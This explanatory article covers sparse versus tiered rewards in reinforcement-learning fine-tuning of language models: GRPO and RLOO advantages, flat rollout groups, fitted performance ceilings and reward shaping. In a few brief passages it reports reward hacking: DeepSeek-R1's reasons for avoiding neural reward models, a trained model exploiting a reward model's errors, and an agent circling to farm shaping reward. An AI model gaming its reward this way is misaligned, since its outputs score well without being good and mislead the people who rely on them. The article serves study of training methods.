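# Sparse and tiered rewards in reinforcement-learning fine-tuning of language models: learning speed and the performance ceiling

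## How rewards train a language model, and what a performance ceiling is

Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning is a late stage of training a language model, after the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus. The model produces outputs for a set of tasks, a program or a second model gives each output a numerical score (the reward), and a training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward outputs more likely. AI laboratories use the method heavily for mathematics, programming and work with software tools, because a program can often check whether the results in these areas are right.

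A training team has to decide which outputs earn a reward. For example, an agent (a language model that writes and runs code over many turns) might enter machine-learning contests like those on the website Kaggle. In each contest, it builds a model that makes predictions from data, and a high enough place on the leaderboard wins a bronze, silver or gold medal. The team could reward only gold, or it could use stepped rewards, with some reward for bronze, more for silver and the full amount for gold. In *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents both ways, and the agents with stepped rewards won more medals.

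Tiered rewards may let the agent improve sooner, because it can earn bronze long before gold. They may also change how good the agent is once further training stops helping. Tiered rewards often do speed up early training, but controlled experiments from 2025 and 2026 have produced conflicting results on whether they raise the final level.

### The training loop

Each training step starts with a prompt, here the description of a contest and its data. The model answers the prompt several times. It picks each token (a word or piece of a word) at random from a probability distribution, so the attempts differ. Together, the attempts form the rollout group. Zhou and colleagues sampled four attempts per contest, while *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced one of the two algorithms below, used 64 per mathematics question. A checking program or a reward model then gives each attempt its reward.

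The raw reward means little by itself. A reward of 0.5 is a good result if the other attempts at the same contest got 0, and a poor one if they got 1. The algorithm therefore converts each reward into an advantage, which measures how far the attempt lies above or below its group. Older methods such as Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) train a second network, the value model, to estimate what reward to expect, and this network is typically about as large as the language model itself. *DeepSeekMath* dropped the value model and took the group's own average as the yardstick. The result was Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For attempt i it computes

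advantage(i) = (r(i) − μ) / σ

where r(i) is the reward of the attempt, μ the mean of the group's rewards and σ their standard deviation.

REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, or RLOO, compares each attempt only with the others:

advantage(i) = r(i) − (mean of the other N − 1 rewards)

where N is the size of the group. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, applied this estimator to training on human preferences and credit it to Kool and co-workers, who proposed it in 2019. Leaving an attempt's own reward out of its yardstick keeps the estimate unbiased: averaged over many samples, the update points where the true gradient of the expected reward points.

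The RLOO advantage simplifies to N/(N − 1) times (r(i) − μ). It differs from the GRPO advantage only in that constant factor, which is about 1.07 in a group of 16, and in GRPO's division by σ.

Suppose a contest's bronze, silver and gold medals are worth 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and that of four attempts, two win nothing, one wins bronze and one wins silver.

| Attempt | Gold-only reward | Stepped reward | GRPO advantage, stepped | RLOO advantage, stepped |
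|---|---|---|---|---|
| No medal | 0 | 0 | −0.90 | −0.33 |
| No medal | 0 | 0 | −0.90 | −0.33 |
| Bronze | 0 | 1/3 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Silver | 0 | 2/3 | 1.51 | 0.56 |

The gold-only reward gives all four attempts 0, which makes this a flat group. Every advantage is 0 under either algorithm, so the model learns nothing from the group.

Each step ends with an update to the model's parameters. For every attempt, the algorithm computes the direction of parameter change that would make the attempt more probable and multiplies it by the attempt's advantage, then averages the results to get the update. In the stepped case, the update favours the silver attempt most strongly and the bronze attempt slightly, and makes the two failures less likely. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) points out that GRPO's advantages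 always sum to zero within a group. The model therefore learns entirely from contrasts between attempts at the same prompt. Most implementations also clip the update, which limits how far one step can shift the probabilities, and some add a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. The process then repeats with the next batch of prompts. Zhou and colleagues trained for 100 such steps, and other runs go on for thousands.

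Because GRPO divides by σ, multiplying all rewards in a group by the same positive number does not change the advantages. A group with one bronze and three failures therefore yields the same advantages as a group with one gold and three failures, 1.73 for the medal and −0.58 for each failure. RLOO preserves the difference in value, giving the bronze an advantage of 1/3 and the gold an advantage of 1.

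*Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) shows that when rewards are only 0 or 1, RLOO and GRPO push in the same direction on each prompt but weight the prompts differently. If p is the share of successful attempts, the weight is p(1 − p) under RLOO, up to a constant, and the square root of p(1 − p) under GRPO. Both weights peak when half the attempts succeed. A prompt with one success in 16 gets 23% of the peak weight under RLOO and 48% under GRPO, so GRPO draws more from rare successes. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a trade-off in GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards. The division creates a bias toward prompts whose answers vary little in correctness, but removing it gives less weight to prompts with a few correct answers among many wrong ones, which may be worth learning from.

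### Kinds of reward

A top-only reward goes only to outputs that meet the highest standard, such as gold. The most common kind is the binary reward, which is 1 for a fully correct output and 0 for anything else. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a well-known reasoning model, describes a binary accuracy reward for mathematics. The model must put its final answer in a set place, such as inside a box, and a rule-based program checks it. Few published rewards are purely top-only, though. *DeepSeek-R1* adds a second reward for correct formatting, and the gold-only reward of Zhou and colleagues gives 0.1 for format and 0.9 for gold.

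A graded reward also takes values between zero and the maximum. A graded reward with a few fixed steps is called a tiered reward. The tiered reward of Zhou and colleagues gives up to 0.1 for format, 0.3 for a valid submission file, 0.1 for beating the median human entry, and then 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 for reaching the bronze, silver and gold thresholds. These amounts add up, so a well-formatted attempt with a valid file receives 0.4 even if its result is not competitive, and the total rises to 0.7 at bronze, 0.9 at silver and 1.0 at gold.

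A continuous reward can take any value in a range. One example is box overlap, the subject of a chapter in *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book on this kind of training. The model draws a rectangle around an object in a picture, and the reward is the area shared by its rectangle and the correct one, divided by the total area the two cover. Two equal rectangles that overlap by half give a reward of 1/3. The contests could also have a nearly continuous reward. A benchmark that Zhou and colleagues use for evaluation scores an entry at rank p among N as 1 − p/N, so tenth place out of 200 gives 0.95 and each place gained raises the score.

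The usual graded reward for program code is the pass-rate reward, the fraction of tests that a program passes. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) write this reward and the binary reward in the same notation. With K tests, the pass-rate reward can be 0, 1/K, 2/K and so on up to 1, while the binary reward is 1 only when the program passes every test. A program that passes nine out of ten tests gets a pass-rate reward of 0.9 and a binary reward of 0. The pass-rate reward is in effect tiered when there are three tests and close to continuous when there are a hundred.

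### Two meanings of "sparse"

Researchers call a reward sparse when it arrives late or when few attempts earn much of it, and Zhou and colleagues use both senses in the same paper. When they describe why long agent tasks are hard, they mean that the reward comes only after dozens of exchanges between the agent and the computer. When they compare reward designs, their "sparse reward" is the one that counts only format and gold medals, so very few attempts earn much. Their stepped reward lets more outcomes earn something, but it doesn't reduce the delay, because the medal thresholds still apply to the final submission.

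The dispute over ceilings is about how many of the sampled outputs earn any reward. A separate literature studies rewards that come late. Mishra and colleagues prove that when the reward comes only at the end, GRPO gives every token in an output the same advantage. If one correct step in the middle earned the reward, the filler around it gains just as much. Process rewards, which score each reasoning step, are the natural remedy. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version in which a reward model scores every step of every output and the algorithm normalises these scores across the group. A token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards.

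How much late rewards hurt training in practice is uncertain. Ahmadian and colleagues treated a whole output as a single action with a single reward and lost no performance, but they worked on human preferences for dialogue and summaries, where outputs are much shorter than an agent's session. For reasoning tasks, *DeepSeek-R1* used no neural reward models to judge either the outcome or the process, because such models were susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale training. In reward hacking, the trained model finds outputs that score well without being good.

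The two kinds of sparsity can occur separately. For example, a pass-rate reward gives partial credit but comes only after the program is complete.

### Pass@1 and pass@k

Researchers usually compare runs trained on top-only and graded rewards by their rate of full success. Average training reward is not comparable between them, because a graded reward gives credit for partial successes that a top-only reward scores as zero. Two measures of full success are pass@1, the probability that a single sampled output is fully correct, and pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled outputs is fully correct.

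Li and colleagues estimate pass@k in the standard way. They sample n programs for a problem, with n at least k, and count how many pass every test. Pass@k is the share of all possible sets of k programs from the n that contain at least one correct program. If 2 of 16 programs are correct, pass@1 is 12.5%, pass@8 is 77% and pass@16 is 100%. A simpler estimate subtracts the k-th power of the observed failure rate from one. It gives 66% for pass@8 in this example and is too low on average.

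Which of two models is better can depend on the measure. A model that solves half the problems in a test on every attempt and never solves the other half has a pass@1 of 50%, and so does a model that solves every problem on half its attempts. At pass@16, the first model still scores 50%, while the second scores close to 100%. Training can also make a model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve, which raises pass@1 but leaves pass@k at large k unchanged. A claim that a reward raises the ceiling is therefore incomplete without the measure used.

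### The ceiling as a fitted curve

The performance ceiling of a training run is the level it approaches as compute, the amount of calculation spent on it, grows. Since every run stops somewhere, researchers have to infer the ceiling from the part of the run they have. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, do this with an S-shaped curve that several later papers have taken up:

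R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

Here R(C) is the pass rate after compute C, R0 is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling. Cmid is the compute at which the run has made half of its total gain, because the denominator is 2 when C equals Cmid. B sets how steeply the curve rises around Cmid. A run with a small Cmid or a large B improves quickly, but neither number affects the ceiling. For the standard version of the training recipe that the study arrived at, the fit gave A = 0.610, B = 1.92 and Cmid = 2,542 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for an hour). On that curve, the run has made 79% of its total gain at twice Cmid and 97% at 16,000 GPU-hours. With B = 1, it would have made only 86% at 16,000 GPU-hours.

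The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, and most of the runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. The researchers held back 1,000 problems from the training set and had the model attempt each of them 16 times every 100 training steps. They fitted the curve to the average pass rate, which is in effect pass@1. They left out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when performance rises fast and irregularly. They tried values of A from 0.450 to 0.800 in steps of 0.005 with 100 values of Cmid, fitted B for each pair, and kept the combination with the smallest squared error. Three independent runs of the same recipe gave values of A that differed by at most 0.015 either way, so the researchers treat differences below 0.02 as noise. In the longest test, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours predicted the next 50,000 closely, with A at 0.645. A power law fitted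 to the same data put the ceiling at 1.0, which was plainly wrong because the run was levelling off near 0.65.

Estimates of the ceiling are less reliable when the compute budget is small. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), the plateau typically appears only in a late phase that most runs with limited compute never get near, and several groups instead fit a straight line, which has no ceiling, against the logarithm of compute. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) started with the S-shaped curve and found that its own runs only weakly constrained the ceiling, A. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), the fitted ceiling changed by only 1.1% when the researchers left out parts of the data, but they still use it to supplement long runs, not replace them.

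### What moved the ceiling

Several choices shifted A by more than the margin of error. The loss type, meaning the exact formula that turns advantages into an update, was one: two newer formulas, CISPO and GSPO, reached a much higher ceiling than the loss of DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO. Numerical precision was another. The software that generates outputs and the software that trains on them compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, and doing the model's last layer in 32-bit precision, which shrinks the mismatch, raised A from 0.52 to 0.61. Longer outputs, larger batches and a larger model raised it too, as the fits by Khatri and colleagues show:

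| Run | A | B | Cmid (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe | 0.610 | 1.92 | 2,542 |
| Output limit of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 0.645 | 1.89 | 11,272 |
| Batch size of 2,048 instead of 768 | 0.645 | 1.70 | 10,909 |
| Larger model (Llama-4 Scout) | 0.710 | 1.65 | 4,242 |

The run with longer outputs is the clearest example of a run that learns more slowly but reaches a higher ceiling. At 16,000 GPU-hours it has made only about two thirds of its eventual gain, and anyone who stopped both runs early would have preferred the standard recipe.

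Khatri and colleagues found that other choices mainly changed efficiency, including how the algorithm averages the loss over tokens and prompts and how it normalises advantages. Performance was similar whether the algorithm divided advantages by the standard deviation of the group, by that of the whole batch, or not at all. This suggests that the difference between the GRPO and RLOO formulas matters little for the ceiling, at least with right-or-wrong rewards.

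The paper is inconsistent about two further choices, the data curriculum and the off-policy algorithm (how the system handles outputs from a slightly outdated version of the model). Its abstract says both leave the ceiling more or less unchanged. But the main text reports a higher ceiling from a curriculum that drops any problem once the model solves it at least 90% of the time, and an appendix lists the off-policy algorithm among the few choices that do shift the ceiling. The order of the experiments may partly explain this. The early ones changed one thing at a time in a weak baseline, and several of those changes raised A. The later ones removed one thing at a time from the finished recipe, and every variant ended within 0.02 of the others, even the one that went back to the DAPO loss. An apparent ceiling can therefore come from a defect in the recipe that more than one change would fix.

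Reward shape is missing from both lists. Throughout the study, a correct answer earned +1 and an incorrect one −1, which for GRPO is the same as 1 and 0. The one exception was a penalty that lowered the reward for correct answers that ran too long. It graded answers by length, not quality, and did not improve the final recipe. The experiment closest to the problem of scarce rewards tested what to do with flat groups. Leaving them out of the loss calculation raised the ceiling in the early experiments and made no clear difference to it in the later ones. However, this only stops flat groups from diluting the average, whereas a graded reward would create differences in reward within many of them, so the model could learn from them. Khatri and colleagues name structured and dense rewards as a subject for future work.

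## Why rewarding only the best outputs slows learning

Generating a flat group takes as much compute as generating any other group, but the model learns nothing from it. Training speed under a top-only reward therefore depends heavily on how many groups are flat.

### How often a group is flat

Under a binary reward, a group is flat if every output succeeds or every output fails. Suppose the model succeeds on a prompt with probability p and samples G outputs independently. All of them succeed with probability p^G and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^G, so

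P(flat) = p^G + (1 − p)^G

A group of outputs is flat when they all receive the same reward. The probability of this is a sum with one term per reward level, because the outputs could all land on any one level. In a flat group, the GRPO formula divides zero by zero, and standard implementations then set every advantage to 0, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes.

For example, an agent might enter a contest in groups of eight attempts, winning nothing in 60% of attempts, bronze in 30%, silver in 9% and gold in 1%.

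| Reward | Chance of a flat group | Informative groups |
|---|---|---|
| Gold only | 0.01^8 + 0.99^8 = 92.3% | 7.7% |
| Binary, silver or better | 0.1^8 + 0.9^8 = 43.0% | 57.0% |
| Binary, bronze or better | 0.4^8 + 0.6^8 = 1.7% | 98.3% |
| Four levels | 0.6^8 + 0.3^8 + 0.09^8 + 0.01^8 = 1.7% | 98.3% |

The four-level reward makes almost 13 times as many groups informative as the gold-only reward, but it doesn't produce more gold medals. Over 92% of groups still contain no gold. The best result is bronze in 41% of all groups and silver in 49%, so most of the new signal separates the lower tiers from each other and from failure. A binary reward for bronze or better would make nearly as many groups informative as the four-level reward does.

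These figures are for a single contest. A training set mixes easy and hard prompts, so putting the average success rate into the formula underestimates the share of flat groups. If the model always solves half the problems and never solves the other half, its average success rate is 50%. The formula then predicts that under 1% of groups of eight are flat, but all of them are. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, prove that the error is always an underestimate, because p^G + (1 − p)^G is a convex function of p. They measured the error with a 9-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. At the start of training, the model never solved 57.5% of the problems and always solved 22.5%. Its average success rate of 32.5% implies that 56% of groups of two would be flat, but the true figure was 90%.

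### What dividing by the standard deviation does

When a group has only two different rewards, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap between them, so a single bronze among failures gets the same advantage as a single gold would. *When Right Meets Wrong* (Li, Lan and Qi, 2026) gives the advantages for a binary reward. If a share q of the group succeeds, each success gets √((1 − q)/q) and each failure gets −√(q/(1 − q)). For one success in eight, these are 2.65 and −0.38.

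With failures, bronze, silver and gold worth 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, various groups of eight give these GRPO advantages:

| Group of eight | Nothing | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nothing, 1 gold | −0.38 | | | 2.65 |
| 7 nothing, 1 bronze | −0.38 | 2.65 | | |
| 1 bronze, 7 silver | | −2.65 | 0.38 | |
| 5 nothing, 2 bronze, 1 silver | −0.71 | 0.71 | 2.12 | |
| 4 nothing, 2 bronze, 1 silver, 1 gold | −0.83 | 0.12 | 1.07 | 2.02 |

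Once a group has three or more different rewards, the tier values matter, but only through their relative spacing. When a group contains one gold and one silver medal, the silver also receives some of the positive credit, which lowers the gold's advantage from 2.65 to 2.02.

For binary rewards, this rescaling is mild. The standard deviation of a mixed group of eight lies between 0.33 and 0.5, so the division can favour one group over another by a factor of at most 1.51. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) derive this limit in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* and show that it does not apply to graded rewards. They trained models to answer requests for film, book and music recommendations on Reddit. In one version, the reward for a suggested title was the share of people replying to the request who had named it. If 40 people replied, a title that one of them named could get the same advantage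 as a title that all 40 named. One run with this reward diverged after about 850 steps. Another, with a different model and a control on list length, trained normally, so the researchers regard the 40-fold inflation as a worst case.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also turn a minor bonus into the main thing a model learns. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained agents on household tasks in a text-based simulator. Finishing a task earned 10 points, and improving at predicting what the simulator would show next earned a small bonus. When every attempt in a group failed, the bonus was almost the only difference between the attempts' rewards, and the division scaled it up to full size. Cutting the bonus to a tenth didn't help, and the agents ended up completing 1% of the tasks or fewer at all three bonus sizes Wang tried. Removing only the division brought performance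 back to the level of agents trained without the bonus. This bonus had little to do with success at the task, so a well-chosen tier need not have the same effect, but under GRPO, making a misleading partial reward small doesn't prevent the problem.

One response is to subtract the group average without dividing by the standard deviation. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) points out that the division makes a group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 look like one with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55, and reports faster improvement without it. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), leaving it out helped with dense, noisy rewards and made little difference with sparse, noise-free ones. However, leaving it out can make training worse when a reward has several parts. In *GDPO* (2026), a model learned to call software tools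 with one reward for correctness and another for format. After training, 76% of its outputs had the correct format with the division, and none did without it.

### When rewards hardly differ

A flat group is partly bad luck, since a ninth attempt might have won gold. But a reward that hardly varies slows learning even when the algorithm knows the exact average over all possible outputs. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove that for any prompt x

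‖∇V(x)‖ ≤ 6 · L · γ · s^(2/3)

V(x) is the expected reward, and the left side is the length of its gradient, which determines how strongly training changes the parameters. L is the length of the output in tokens, γ measures how sensitive the model's token scores are to its parameters, and s is the standard deviation of the reward under the current model. If s is close to zero, so is the gradient, even when the expected reward is far below its maximum.

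Rewarding only the best outputs slows learning because of how language models turn scores into probabilities. In the simplest case, where each possible output has its own score, the gradient for that score is the output's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. The gradient is therefore small both for common outputs, whose rewards are close to the average, and for a rare excellent output, whose probability is tiny.

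For the agent in the example, s is 0.10 with the gold-only reward and 0.23 with the evenly stepped one. If gold were a hundred times rarer, s would fall to 0.01 with the gold-only reward but stay at about 0.22 with the stepped one. s only limits how large the gradient can be, so the gradient may be smaller, and it may not lead towards gold.

Razin and Zhou's team tested the theory on seven text-generation datasets with two older models, GPT-2 and T5. Three of the datasets contained many prompts where the reward was low and barely varied. On these prompts, the model had often continued the text instead of doing the task. Reinforcement learning changed their rewards less than those of other prompts. On one question-answering dataset, the correlation between a prompt's initial reward spread and its later change in reward was 0.48 under reinforcement learning and 0.05 under supervised training,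 in which the model imitates written answers.

A later paper, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025), shows how this affects training time. As the reward variance shrinks, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3, so a variance 1,000 times smaller raises the lower limit on training time tenfold. A reward can therefore rank every pair of outputs correctly and still lead to very slow learning if the outputs the model usually produces get nearly the same score.

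The researchers confirmed this with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, using a high-quality reward model as the true reward. They compressed its scores without changing any ranking, which cut the variance from 0.256 to 0.111. Training with the compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate reward models whose variance lay between 0.31 and 0.63. For the first epochs (passes through the training prompts), some of these inaccurate models even raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. With longer training, however, their gains levelled off sooner and could reverse, because the model being trained learned to exploit their errors. Higher variance therefore made early learning faster in this experiment, but the accuracy of the reward mattered more later.

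The variance depends on the model as well as the reward. Razin, Wang and colleagues also prove that the best reward for one starting model can make another learn very slowly. For example, a bronze tier separates the outputs of an agent that wins bronze a third of the time, but it is useless for one that never wins a medal and adds little for one that always wins at least silver.

### Too hard and too easy

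Flat groups can prevent learning almost entirely. In *Exploring Forum Post Retrieval with Generative Modeling*, Li, Liu and colleagues at Meta (2026) trained a model to predict the next post a user would react to. Each post was identified by a code of three tokens, each with 2,048 possible values, and only the exact code earned a reward. About 95% of groups were flat. After 1,000 steps of GRPO, the correct code was among the model's top ten guesses for 6.51% of users, slightly less than the 6.67% before.

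The team also tried a richer reward, which gave more credit the higher the correct post ranked in the model's list. The result was again 6.51%. Most groups did not contain the correct post, so there was nothing to rank. A graded reward reduces the number of flat groups only if it distinguishes between outputs the model produces. The researchers suggest partial credit for codes that begin with the right tokens, which would separate near misses from complete misses. They also suggest the method failed because a three-token output may leave reinforcement learning with little to improve.

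A standard can also be too low. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AFMRL*, trained a model to list the attributes of products so that a shop's search engine could find identical items. The reward was recall at k, the share of matching products that appear among the first k results. The reward was too sparse at k = 10 and saturated at k = 100, where it differed too little between outputs, and k = 50 worked best. But when the reward also took the order of the results into account, k = 10 was best.

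Saturation becomes more likely as the model improves, because p^G grows with p. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports a run on mathematics problems, with groups of eight, in which the share of flat groups rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late in training. *Save Your Saturated Data* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied the extreme case by training a model only on problems it had solved in all eight of its initial attempts. GRPO raised the average score over eight benchmarks from 28.2 to 28.9 for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 35.8 to 38.7 for a 4-billion-parameter model.

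New differences in reward do not always help. The same researchers added a score for how unusual an output's reasoning was within its group. This broke the ties between correct answers, but both models ended up slightly worse than before training. Adding a score from a reward model worked better, with averages of 29.6 and 40.2.

The Reddit experiments come closest to showing what happens when flat groups become rarer but the reward stays binary. Originally, a title earned a reward only if one randomly chosen reply had named it, and 55% to 80% of comparisons between lists gave no signal, depending on the dataset. When Li, Jiang and colleagues rewarded titles named in any reply, that share fell to between 12% and 38%. Training then matched the original method's 2,000-step result in 25% to 53% of the steps.

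Most of the advantage was temporary. On the film data, the new method led by about 1.5 percentage points after 2,000 steps at each of three model sizes. Once both methods had stopped improving, the leads were 0.14, 0.83 and 0.08 points, and only the 0.83-point lead was statistically significant. The change also removed the randomness in which reply counted, so fewer flat groups are only part of the explanation. Even so, the shrinking lead is what one would expect if flat groups mainly waste training time.

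### Remedies that leave the reward alone

The simplest way to reduce the number of flat groups without adding reward levels is to sample more outputs per prompt. In the example with 1% gold, a group needs 69 attempts for an even chance of containing a gold medal, and about 400 to be informative as often as a group of eight with four reward levels. Larger groups also don't produce more gold medals per attempt. On average, eight groups of eight contain 0.64 gold medals in total, the same as one group of 64.

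Some prompts produce flat groups, in which every answer earns the same reward, at any practical group size. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) lists 190 mathematics problems on which a small model's 512 attempts were either all right or all wrong. When the success rate is less extreme, a modest increase in group size can help a lot. Nie and colleagues found that 69% of groups of four were flat in a training run on GSM8K, and accuracy rose only from 25.5% to 28.4% after 200 steps. With groups of eight, it reached 81.7%, although they also changed some other settings.

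Another remedy is to discard flat groups and refill the batch with informative ones, as DAPO does, so that every update uses a full batch. But generating the discarded outputs still takes computing time, as *Selective Rollout* (2026) points out. If 1% of attempts earn gold, the system has to generate about 13 groups of eight, or just over 100 attempts, for each group it keeps. GRESO saves some of this computing time by using results from earlier passes through the data to predict which prompts will produce flat groups.

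When gold is rare, the remaining groups also overstate the success rate on the prompt. If only 1% of attempts win gold, the average success rate in the groups with mixed results is 13%, so a gold medal looks less exceptional than it is. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) analyses this bias and shows that dividing by the standard deviation doesn't remove it.

A fixed baseline lets the model learn from flat groups instead. Nie and colleagues gave every correct output an advantage of +1 and every wrong one −1, regardless of the rest of the group. When all the outputs in a group are wrong, training then pushes the model away from all of them, and the researchers prove that on average this raises the chance of at least one success per group. With groups of four, accuracy on the GSM8K test reached 73.8%, against 28.4% with the group average. With groups of eight, the gap was smaller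 (85.8% against 81.7%), which fits the explanation that flat groups were the problem.

The 45-point gap probably overstates the benefit. In a separate test on 200 of the questions, with a limit of 512 tokens per answer, the untrained model already had a pass@1 of 81.4%. Training raised this to 85.3% with the group average and 93.2% with the fixed baseline. Much of the 45-point gap may therefore come from learning to answer briefly or in the expected format. At pass@100, the two trained models were almost level, at 99.0% and 99.4%. On a harder mathematics test with groups of eight, the fixed baseline scored 29.3% over three runs, compared with 32.3% for the group average.

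The main drawback of a fixed baseline is noise. If 1% of outputs succeed, the other 99% get the full advantage of −1. Their contributions to the gradient mostly cancel out over many samples, leaving a small remainder in the useful direction. Subtracting the average reward is meant to reduce this kind of noise. In Nie and colleagues' runs with groups of four, accuracy ranged from 64.6% to 90.1% with the fixed baseline and only from 26.5% to 30.6% with the group average.

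Yang and colleagues tried a related trick on their saturated problems. They added three imaginary failures to each group when computing the advantages, so that correct answers got a positive advantage even when there were no wrong ones. With the smaller model, this scored 30.7, compared with 28.9 for plain GRPO, but with the larger model it scored 35.9, compared with 38.7. Real failures worked better. When the researchers told the model to write wrong solutions on purpose and put two of them in each group of eight, the scores rose to 31.5 for the smaller model and 41.2 for the larger one.

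For prompts that are too hard, Razin, Zhou and colleagues recommend a short phase of supervised training before reinforcement learning. Raising the learning rate or making the sampling more random was not enough in their experiments. On some datasets, supervised training on 1% of the prompts let reinforcement learning reach 96% of the reward it reached after supervised training on all of them. Supervised training requires good example answers, which may be hard to get for tasks where the model almost never reaches the top standard.

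## When a graded reward changes what the best policy is

A model's policy is the probability it gives each possible output for each prompt. The best policy under a reward is the one with the highest expected reward, and a training run that met no obstacles would eventually reach it. If a graded reward and a top-only reward have the same best policy, they have the same ceiling in principle, and any difference in results must arise during training. Otherwise, even perfect training will produce models with different policies.

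### Extra rewards that cancel out

Researchers studied this problem long before language models. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal and rewarded it for riding towards the goal, but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) give a small numerical example in which every step loses the agent 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. If each step towards the goal earns an extra 3 points, a step forward and a step back together earn 2 − 1 = 1 point, so an agent that shuttles back and forth forever can collect more points than an agent that reaches the goal.

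Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which might measure how close the state is to the goal. A step from state s to state s′ then earns the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In Klassen's example, with potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the road and no discounting, a step forward still earns an extra 3, but a step back now loses 3. The round trip costs 2 points, just as it did without the extra reward.

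The same cancellation happens over any sequence of steps. The agent gains each state's potential on arrival and loses it on departure, so after T steps only the two ends remain:

total extra reward = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

The starting state s_0 is the same for every policy. If the last term is zero or the same for every policy, the extra rewards shift every policy's expected total by the same amount, so the order of the policies and the best policy stay the same. Ng and his co-authors also proved that potential-based rewards are the only additions that guarantee an unchanged best policy without further knowledge of the environment, apart from trivial changes such as multiplying all rewards by a positive number.

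A potential can still make learning much faster. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several standard algorithms, adding these rewards has the same effect as starting the learner with better estimates of the reward each action will bring. Bahrpeyma (2026) warns in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* against assuming that this equivalence holds for neural networks. The theorem identifies the best policy but does not guarantee that training a large network will find it.

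Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, took the single score that a reward model gives a finished reply and spread it over the reply's tokens according to how much each one contributed. They present this as potential-based shaping, where the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far and each new token is a step. They did not expect it alone to lead to a better optimum. On a dialogue dataset, the average test score was 5.94 with the single score, 5.91 and 5.86 with two ways of spreading it, and 6.58 after a search for the best mixture of spreading methods. Since spreading a score doesn't change its total, the gain presumably came from easier optimisation.

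### Why medals are a new objective

A tiered reward for finished outputs breaks the condition on the last term, even though it resembles potential-based shaping in that silver is a step on the way to gold. To turn a gold-only reward into a tiered one through potentials, the designer would have to give a finished silver attempt a potential of, say, 0.6 and a finished failure a potential of 0, so the final term would depend on what the model did. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the final state needs a potential of zero because no later step can subtract it. Any other value biases the total and could change the best policy.

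Setting the final potential to zero would restore the guarantee, but it would also remove the benefit of the tiers. The agent would collect 0.6 on reaching silver standard and lose it on submitting, so a silver attempt and a failure would have the same total. GRPO and RLOO compare only these totals when they score whole outputs, so a group without gold would still provide no learning signal. An extra reward can make such a group informative only by giving its outputs different totals, which breaks the guarantee.

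Some researchers give up the guarantee of an unchanged best policy for a stronger effect on learning speed. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that when only the goal earns a reward and the final potential is zero, all attempts that miss the goal have the same return. Its method therefore doesn't require the final potential to be zero. A training team that rewards bronze and silver also gives up the guarantee, because it has replaced the objective. Whether the new objective has the same best policy depends on the task.

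### When the top standard is within reach

A graded reward doesn't change the best policy if the model can reliably earn gold. Suppose that for every prompt some output is certain to earn gold, and that the model is flexible enough to produce such an output every time. A policy that always earns gold then has an expected reward of 1, and any policy that sometimes falls short has less. This is true under the gold-only reward and under any graded reward in which bronze and silver are both worth less than gold, whatever their exact values or order.

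A program earns the full pass-rate reward only if it passes every test, as with the binary reward. If a model could learn to solve every training problem, both rewards would favour the same final behaviour. Any difference between their performance ceilings would then have to come from optimisation, such as a run that gets stuck passing nine tests out of ten, or from limits on what the model can represent.

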